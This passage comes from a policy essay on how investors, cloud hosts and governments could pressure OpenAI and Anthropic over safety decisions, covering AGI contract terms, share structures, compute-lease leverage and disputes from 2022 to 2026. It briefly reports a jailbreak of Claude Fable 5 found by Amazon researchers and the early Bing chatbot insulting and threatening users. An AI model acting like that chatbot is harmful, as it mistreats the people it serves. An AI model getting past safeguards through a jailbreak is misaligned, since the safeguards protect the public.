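The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI, under which OpenAI would reach it when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profit is a poor measure of danger because a model could help someone design a weapon long before it earned that much, and a very profitable model might be harmless.

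In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received about 27 percent of it, and the two companies rewrote their agreement, which they changed again in April 2026. The table shows the main terms over time, taken from the companies' own announcements.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
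|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on the answer |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Excludes AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
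| Where OpenAI runs and sells its models | Microsoft only until January 2025, then a right of first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal; outside developers reach the models only through Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, with new products normally appearing on Microsoft's first |

With the expert panel in place, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. The companies did not say who would choose the panel's members, so its independence is hard to judge. They also agreed that "appropriate safety guardrails" would apply to Microsoft's use of models developed after AGI, but did not say what those guardrails were.

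Two less prominent terms from October 2025 are closer to actual safety decisions. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. These thresholds were well above the size of the systems then used to train the leading models. The contract directly affects how large a training run Microsoft may carry out, although its purpose was presumably commercial.

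The other term let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential research until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined this research to include models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so Microsoft might have had a claim even to a model that OpenAI judged too dangerous to release. Anyone assessing a lab's promise to withhold a dangerous model should check whether the lab has licensed unreleased models to a partner.

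The April 2026 terms made declaring AGI less consequential. OpenAI now owes its revenue share through 2030 whatever its technology achieves, so it saves no money by declaring AGI and Microsoft has less reason to resist. This should make an honest announcement easier. But OpenAI's board has lost most of the original safeguard, because Microsoft keeps its licence to the models through 2032 even if they amount to AGI.

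### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic's largest partners own a good deal of the company but can vote on very little. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock was for sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
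| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company organised by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

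At present the lack of votes makes little difference to the partners, because the founders would outvote them anyway. Amazon's financial interest is about a fifth of the company. If all of it carried ordinary votes, Amazon would still have just under 10 percent of the total, because the founders' single share carries 50.1 percent. Public shareholders are in a similar position. They bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in November, including a small number from existing holders (Anthropic, 2026), and those shares are only about 6 percent of the company.

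The restriction on partners will matter more if the founders leave. According to Lichtenberg, the founders lose control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then decide what the founders decide now, and Amazon and Google would still have no votes on their Class N shares. Those shares generally become Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner cannot gain votes by keeping them.

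The trust is the part of this structure closest to safety decisions, because the directors it elects could dismiss a reckless chief executive and its trustees do not profit from a faster release. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors who delayed a profitable model could cite this duty in their legal defence, although nothing obliges them to delay it.

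The trust's practical effect is less certain. Lichtenberg notes that its power has no end date but that the company can amend it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so until then the safeguard depends a good deal on what several thousand employees, many with valuable shares, would accept.

None of this limits what a partner can obtain by contract. Google has no votes at Anthropic's shareholder meetings, but much of the funding it has promised depends on conditions, including revenue targets. Management could feel pressure to meet these conditions when deciding whether to delay a model, even without a vote by the trust or the shareholders.

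### Musk's claim that SpaceX can take back its computers

SpaceX leases compute to Anthropic and has reported no shares in the company, so any power it has over Anthropic's safety decisions has to come from the lease. When the companies announced the lease in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute "if their AI engages in actions that harm ...". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

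No published term supports Musk's statement as he worded it. Two weeks later, Willison reproduced a passage from SpaceX's prospectus that lets either company end the agreements on 90 days' notice and includes no condition about harm. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic described the same kind of exit in its own prospectus, with later dates.

Musk may have been describing the right to leave the deal by giving notice. SpaceX does not need a reason to use that right, so it could leave over harm to humanity. This is probably the most likely reading, because it requires no secret clause. It also fits what SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC in June, when they relied on how easily either side could leave.

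The contracts could still contain acceptable-use rules or a power of suspension that SpaceX did not consider important enough to describe to investors. Musk has given details of this lease before they appeared in a filing. Kolodny reported in late May, in *Elon Musk's social media comments on SpaceX-Anthropic deal raise transparency concerns*, that his posts about it went beyond SpaceX's prospectus of more than 300 pages. One of those details, a longer minimum period, later appeared in the final version. No harm clause has appeared, although both companies have since amended their filings.

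The two readings differ on who would judge the harm. A written clause might define harm, require evidence and let Anthropic dispute the finding before a court or an arbitrator. Under the right to leave on notice, SpaceX would decide alone, in practice through Musk, who runs the company, and would not have to show that any harm had occurred.

In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic", but in May, after spending time with its senior staff over a week, he said he was impressed. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* attributed the change partly to business, because SpaceX had idle chips and was about to sell shares to the public. Musk also owns a competing model, Grok, and was suing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Because he has so many interests in the result, his finding would be difficult to take at face value, whether or not he found harm.

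Even so, the threat of losing a large data centre after a serious incident gives Anthropic one more reason to prevent incidents. But it also gives Anthropic a reason to play them down or to avoid criticising the host. A clause with a clear definition and an outside judge would keep more of the benefit, because Anthropic would know what to avoid and could report a minor incident without fearing that it would lose the data centre.

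The right to end the agreement is also slow to take effect. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, neither company can give notice before January 2027, and service would continue for about three months after notice. If Claude began causing serious harm in December 2026, SpaceX could not use this right to recover any of the computers until about April 2027. An emergency power of the kind Musk seemed to describe would have to come from a clause that neither company has published.

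## Measuring who could pressure whom

From early 2027, SpaceX and Anthropic will each be able to give notice on their lease without giving a reason. The influence this gives either company depends on what each would lose if the lease ended. A host has little power over a tenant that could move its work in a week, and it would hurt itself by ending the lease if it could not find another tenant.

### Estimating leverage

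Leverage in a hosting deal depends mainly on four quantities, which an outsider can estimate at least roughly:

1. The share of the tenant's capacity that comes from this host. A lab that loses a twentieth of its chips can postpone some experiments, but a lab that loses half may have to choose between its research and its customers.
2. The time the tenant needs to replace the capacity, compared with the notice period. If replacement takes nine months and the notice period is three, the tenant goes without for six.
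3. The cost of moving, which includes paying two hosts at once for a while, adapting software to the new machines and giving customers slower service.
4. The host's own loss if the tenant leaves.

These give an approximate loss for each side:

- Tenant's loss = months without the capacity × what the capacity is worth each month beyond its rent + cost of moving
- Host's loss = months the chips stand empty × monthly rent + any later cut in the rent

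A host's threat to end a lease can work if the tenant would lose less by giving in than by losing the capacity, and if the tenant believes the threat. Suppose ending a lease would cost a lab $4 billion and its host $1 billion, and the host wants the lab to release a model before finishing its safety tests. If the early release is worth only $200 million to the host, the lab can reasonably refuse, because the host would lose five times that amount by carrying out the threat. The host might still end the lease to show its other tenants that it carries out its threats, though they could decide to depend on it less as a result.

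### Hold-up and outside options

An AI company that rents compute from a competitor usually has a weaker bargaining position once it starts using the competitor's machines. It adapts its software to those machines and promises its own customers a service that relies on them, and it would lose much of this investment by leaving. The competitor can then demand better terms than it could have got at the start. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

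How much the host can demand depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it would get if the talks failed. In the simplest version of John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally. Real companies rarely split it so evenly, but the theory shows whether a change in circumstances raises or lowers the price.

A hypothetical lab needs a year of computing capacity. The host could rent the same chips to another customer for $1.0 billion, and the lab could get similar chips elsewhere for $1.2 billion. Once the lab is using the host's chips, leaving would cost it a further $0.6 billion.

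| Situation | Least the host would accept | Most the lab would pay | Price if they split the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lab moves in | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.10 billion |
| After the lab moves in | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.40 billion |
| After the lab moves in, if the host would need six months to find another tenant | $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.15 billion |

Once the lab has moved in, the host can charge $300 million more for the same computers. The host could also keep the rent unchanged and ask for something else worth up to $300 million, such as early access to the lab's next model or a say in its release date. Hold-up could therefore affect a safety decision without visibly changing the price. But the host loses most of its advantage if it would struggle to find another tenant.

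A contract with a fixed price and no early exit prevents hold-up until it expires. The risk arises at renewal or once the host can give notice. Musk, for example, said the SpaceX lease might end or continue at a different price.

The risk also depends on the type of chip. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, and many other hosts offer them, so moving should be fairly easy. Much of what Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google runs on chips those companies designed, which few other hosts have. Anthropic told investors that moving work to another cloud would take a lot of time and money and could make its computing less efficient, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026), an article in a Chinese-language newspaper. But the contracts with Amazon and Google run into the 2030s, so SpaceX can put pressure on Anthropic much sooner, even though Anthropic would find it harder to leave Amazon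 or Google.

### What Anthropic would lose

Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much of its capacity comes from SpaceX. Forlini reports that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, SpaceX received $5.03 billion from the customer Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Anthropic's spending on other suppliers stayed near the second-quarter total, almost half of its compute spending in the third quarter went to SpaceX. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of the chips, because Anthropic paid well above its usual rates for short-term capacity that quarter.

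Anthropic would struggle to replace so much capacity in 90 days. It has signed contracts for far more than it would lose, but some of that supply, from Google and others, will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, warned that contracted capacity is different from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online".

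The later notice dates give Anthropic some extra time. In early December 2026 it had about four months before it could lose the capacity under one of its agreements with SpaceX, and almost six before it could lose the rest. Musk has also promised, "We won't leave them hanging and will provide a reasonable off-ramp" (quoted in Parameter's *Musk reveals SpaceX Anthropic compute agreement is short term lease*). He added that SpaceX might need the computers back if compute became very scarce, which is when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace them.

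The only published estimate of the moving cost comes from Rolfes's *Anthropic* (June 2026), which put an emergency move at $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity, changes to Anthropic's systems and the cost of slower service. Rolfes did not show how he reached the estimate. Anthropic was then due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so the estimate equals 2.4 to 4 months of payments.

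The rent at full delivery is now about two and a half times as high. Scaling the estimate in proportion gives $7.4 billion to $12.4 billion, but this is probably too high, because much of the software work costs about the same for 300,000 chips as for 600,000. Only the cost of spare capacity grows with the number of chips and their price. Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to different chips and clouds, which Forlini says reduces its dependence on any one supplier. A range of $5 billion to $12 billion seems reasonable, though confidence in it is low. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could afford even the top of that range, and its main problem would be finding chips.

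The largest loss is also the hardest to measure. According to Kahn's figures, research took about four-fifths of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that is still roughly true, Anthropic could lose SpaceX's chips and keep serving most of its customers by taking chips from research. That would delay its next models, and its safety researchers might lose chips too.

The chip lease probably gives SpaceX more power to slow Anthropic down than to speed it up. If SpaceX threatened to take the chips back unless Anthropic started a training run sooner, the threat would be fairly weak, because a lab that has decided to wait needs fewer training chips. A threat to take them back unless Anthropic stopped a training run would be much stronger, because Anthropic could lose the run whether or not it complied.

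### What SpaceX would lose

SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. Customer B supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Stanciuc noted that this made it a bigger customer than the US government. 杨 reports in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* that only one other customer was above 10 percent, at 16.6 percent, and suggests that this figure may combine several government agencies. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the same quarter.

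SpaceX assured the SEC that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers. That was plausible when the contract was worth $15 billion a year. It is less plausible at about $37 billion, because only a few companies could rent that much at short notice, and one of them is OpenAI, which Musk was suing when the lease began. SpaceX could divide the capacity among smaller tenants, but that would take longer, and some might be unable to pay.

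SpaceX would lose about $3.1 billion in rent, less a small saving on electricity, for each month that all the chips went unrented. PitchBook estimated in June that moving would cost Anthropic at most four months' rent. After four months without a tenant, SpaceX would have lost more than Anthropic had spent on moving, though Anthropic would have other losses too. SpaceX could lose even more from a fall in market prices than from that vacancy. Accepting 20 percent less rent from June 2027 to May 2029 would cost it about $15 billion.

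SpaceX could also use the chips for its own models. The prospectus passage that Willison reproduced mentions Grok 5, which SpaceX was then training at its Colossus II site. Using the chips this way would replace the rent only if Grok earned as much from them as Anthropic pays. Musk seems doubtful. *Sell compute because we can't compete* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports his warning that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. By late November, Anthropic and Google were bringing in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

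Lenders may also care about the lease. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. SpaceX has such revenue from rockets and Starlink satellite internet, so it is safer than most companies that rent out chips. But losing a third of its revenue would make it harder to borrow for the next data centre.

Either company could seriously damage the other, and which has the advantage depends on the market for chips. SpaceX has the stronger position while chips are scarce, because it can probably find new tenants sooner than Anthropic can find new capacity. If many new data centres opened in 2027 and prices fell, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a discount. This estimate needs updating whenever rental prices change, even if the contract stays the same.

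### Whether firm commitments punish a pause

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks of SpaceX's capacity costs about $4.3 billion, at $3.1 billion a month.

Anthropic owes the $4.3 billion whether or not it makes such a pause, so that sum should not be counted as a cost of pausing. A pause costs a lab the value of what the chips would have produced, minus the value of what they produce instead. A lab with more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic had in May 2026, can switch its training chips to inference and earn money immediately.

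Suppose that half of the SpaceX capacity was meant for training. Over six weeks, that half costs about $2.1 billion. If customers can use 80 percent of it, capacity worth about $430 million sits idle. If they can use only 20 percent, the idle capacity is worth $1.7 billion. Other research could use some of it, including safety research, which often has to compete for chips.

The capacity would go to waste in a few situations:

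- Customers already have all the service they want at the current price.
- The lab has found a danger in the model it is selling, so it has to restrict that model as well as stop training the next one.
- The pause lasts so long that customers leave for a rival's better model, while the lab still owes payments that it planned around rapid growth.

The last possibility probably puts the most pressure on Anthropic. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract. By November it owed Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion.

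Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models compared poorly with OpenAI's for a while. Revenue still rose 45 percent in those three months. This suggests that Anthropic could fall behind for a few weeks without a financial crisis, though one quarter is weak evidence and earlier contracts may have helped.

Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year from October 2026. A longer pause, of six months, during that year would coincide with about $35 billion of those payments, more than a quarter of its cash. Revenue would cover much of this as long as customers stayed. But Anthropic now also has public shareholders, who will see its revenue every quarter. R&D World pointed out the tension between suggesting a pause in AI development and preparing to report revenue to investors who want to see costly compute pay off.

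### Leverage through sales

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. Sales through their clouds made up 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to Sing Tao Daily. The share was 11 percent in 2023.

The cloud company normally collects the customer's payment, takes its fee and passes on the rest. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) describes a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. By Reuters' calculation, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected for Anthropic in 2025, $351 million in all. At the end of that year they were also collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, so a dispute could delay payments to Anthropic as well as its sales.

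The fees may be rising. Anthropic paid sales partners $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase equal to about a third of its sales through the three clouds. Some of this money may have gone to other partners, so it does not prove that the clouds now keep a third of those sales. But a third is far above 16 percent, so the share is worth checking in Anthropic's next quarterly report.

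The 48 percent figure overstates the clouds' leverage because, if one cloud stopped selling Claude, many customers would buy it from Anthropic or through another cloud. If one cloud handled half of the clouds' Claude sales and a third of its customers gave up Claude, Anthropic would lose 8 percent of its revenue. Both proportions are guesses, and a better estimate would need data on how many customers are loyal to the model and how many to the cloud.

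A cloud company can also apply pressure without removing Claude. It could tell its sales staff to recommend its own model first, and Anthropic warned investors that its partners might do this. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which would help them undercut it. If Anthropic wanted to withhold a model from a cloud to run more tests, the cloud company could promote a rival model in response, and outsiders would be unable to prove that the delay was the reason.

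Google and Amazon would lose money as shareholders if they used such tactics. Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September, so every 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost it about $2.4 billion. Amazon is therefore unlikely to seriously harm Anthropic over a small dispute about one model. Microsoft has agreed to invest up to $5 billion, so it has much less reason as a shareholder to hold back.

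### When a host does not want to supply a rival

A host can pressure a growing lab without cancelling existing deals, by declining to sell it the extra capacity it needs each year. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, October 2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

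A host that refuses to rent chips to a competitor may have none to spare for anyone. One way to check is to see whether it is renting similar chips to customers that do not compete with it. The companies have not stopped supplying Anthropic, whose minimum commitment to Google rose again in early November. They may sell some capacity while keeping the newest or earliest chips for themselves.

Even partial reluctance strengthens SpaceX's position, because it leaves Anthropic with fewer alternatives. It also means that contracts with several hosts protect Anthropic less than they appear to. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all wanted their chips for their own models, Anthropic could have trouble getting compute from all three at once.

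### Ways to reduce the pressure

A lab that uses several hosts reduces the share of its chips that any one of them can take away. If five hosts each supply a fifth of the chips and one leaves, the other four must each supply a quarter more to make up for it. They can do this only if they have spare chips, so using several hosts protects the lab least during a shortage. More hosts can also mean more copies of the model weights to protect.

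Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for five years. This should reduce its dependence on competitors, but Forlini reports that the rent comes to $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic would be less exposed to hold-up, which might make it easier to resist a host, but the fixed payments might make a long pause harder to afford.

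A longer notice period would give the lab time to replace the capacity it was losing. If replacement takes about nine months, the host should have to give at least nine months' notice. The tenant's notice period could be shorter, because the host can probably find a new tenant faster than the lab can find new chips. SpaceX would presumably charge for the longer notice, since Musk asked for the short term. A longer period would also delay a host that wanted to stop serving a dangerous model, so the contract would need a separate emergency power to suspend service.

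A contract could also reduce payments during a safety pause. The host would take back the unused chips, rent them to someone else if it could, and credit the lab with the income. A host would more readily agree to postpone the remaining payments than to cancel them. The lab might describe a fall in demand as a safety pause, so an outside evaluator should confirm the reason for the pause, and the relief should have a time limit.

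A serious drawback of this clause is that the company most eager to rent the chips may be a rival that has not paused, in which case the pause would help that rival train faster. The contract could limit the new tenant to serving users, but a host would find that hard to check. Since the paused lab can often use the chips to serve its own customers, payment relief seems most useful when the lab has to withdraw a model it already sells.

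The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023, makes it easier to change cloud companies. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025. A cloud company can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, cloud companies may not charge for switching, including for transferring the customer's data out.

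The Act would do little for Anthropic in a dispute with SpaceX. It protects cloud customers in the EU, so it probably does not cover a lease between two American companies for chips in Tennessee. It defines a cloud service as a shared pool of computing that customers can draw on as needed, which may not describe a data centre reserved for one tenant. Services built mainly for a single customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges. The Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, which could leave a lab owing much of its minimum payment. Most importantly, the Act helps customers who want to leave a provider, but a lab whose provider is ending the lease needs more time and another supply of chips.

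It could do more to reduce leverage through sales. A European business that buys Claude through a cloud company could move its data out more cheaply and buy from Anthropic directly. If enough customers could do this, a cloud company would have less power to punish Anthropic for delaying or restricting a model.

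## How partners have acted when safety decisions were contested

Amazon could do Anthropic a great deal of harm as its investor, its host and a seller of its models. Only past disputes can help show whether it would. In each of the four best-known disputes since 2022, a partner of OpenAI or Anthropic was close to a contested safety decision. The evidence in most of these disputes comes partly from unnamed sources, and in all four the partner's conduct has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve leverage.

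### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. It switched off both three days after releasing them.

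*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon researchers testing Fable found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards), and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other labs.

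On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an order under export control law, which lets the government restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

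Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon keeps those discussions private. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. This differs slightly from the account that Jassy raised the subject himself, and Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests at the White House's request.

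Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company wrote that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair legal process. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given notice of the release several times without hearing an objection, and then had 90 minutes to take the models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

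Administration officials described a longer exchange, and one told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. The two sides still disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic has offered more evidence about the severity of the jailbreak. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Her opinion is useful but not fully independent, because Anthropic chose her to read the report.

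The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic added that testers at the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

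Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily someone could find the technique. With such a scale, Amazon and Anthropic might have agreed in June on whether the finding was urgent.

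An article in the Miami Herald argued that if a cloud provider can trigger export controls by going to the Treasury Secretary, large hosts have new leverage over the labs that depend on them. But no account describes Amazon threatening Anthropic or asking it for anything. Amazon also had a lot to lose on its Anthropic shares. It recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The newsletter article *Investor and Informant*, by aicentral, points out that Amazon sells competing models, which the controls did not affect. Any extra sales of those models over nineteen days would have been tiny compared with what Amazon could lose on its shares.

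A simpler explanation is that Amazon, which runs computers for banks and governments, found something that alarmed its researchers and told the authorities without expecting them to go so far. The government might have acted without Jassy's call. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials on the same Thursday and Friday. A Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost some trust in Anthropic after it gave more organisations access to Mythos.

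Amazon's ties to Anthropic probably made the warning more persuasive. Amazon could have tested Fable without them, since the model was on public sale. But Sacks stressed that the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, and officials could hardly dismiss a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic as a jealous rival. Labs have now seen how much effect such a warning can have, so they may show their next models to large hosts earlier and give the hosts' objections more weight, even if no host ever makes a threat.

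The government's leverage did more than Amazon's to bring about the settlement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed the sale. Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations by then, although Anthropic says Amazon helped review the evidence.

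### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In the spring of 2026 the US government tried to use Anthropic's business ties against it. The contested safety decision was Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a special version through Anthropic's partners' platforms.

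The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

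On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

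Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the American military. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost its main hosts, its cloud sales and much of its chip supply. The formal letters that reached Anthropic on 4 March were much narrower. The letter at issue in the California case excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems but did not forbid contractors from dealing with it on other work.

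The three cloud companies read the designation narrowly. Microsoft told CNBC in early March that its lawyers had studied it and that the company would keep offering Claude to customers other than the department. Google and Amazon said much the same within about a day. Microsoft also filed a brief in the California case on 10 March supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary block. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in the week of the deadline that he hoped the two sides would settle, but that it would not be the end of the world if they didn't.

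Some of the industry's response came through trade groups, which let companies object without doing so in their own names. In early March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, wrote to Hegseth to express concern. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) later criticised a ruling in the government's favour for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

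Partners may have been less supportive in private. Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors wanted it to calm the dispute and that Amodei had discussed the matter with Jassy. Jassy's advice is not public, but Anthropic kept both restrictions.

Self-interest explains the cloud companies' conduct well enough. Reading the designation narrowly let them keep their military contracts and go on selling Claude to other customers. They also had their own reasons to dislike a rule that let a cabinet official ban a supplier over a contract dispute. They never had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the episode is weak evidence of which they would have chosen.

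Rivals without such ties did more to weaken Anthropic's position. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

The litigation is unfinished, and two federal courts have reached opposite results. The Department of War relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

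- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no legal authority for the ban on contractors' dealings with it. Her order permanently blocks that designation but leaves the department free to choose another AI supplier, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported.
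- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, because in her view the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

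In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would agree to the rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch.

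Under the Washington ruling, a lab's safety restriction can count as a supply-chain risk. A cloud company that hosts a lab's models and sells them to the military would lose those sales if the department designated the lab a risk. If the ruling stands, the cloud company has a reason to ask the lab for looser restrictions before a dispute begins.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2022 to 2023

The oldest dispute is also the clearest example of a partner bypassing a safety check. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model. After the article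 appeared, it confirmed that small tests had used it and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Microsoft already had the model, so it did not need leverage to run a small trial without the safety review. The best innocent explanation is that a product team saw the trial as routine and nobody asked whether it counted as a release. Microsoft was also in a hurry to challenge Google in search. When it launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. An earlier review might have caught this behavior. There is no public record of any penalty for skipping the review.

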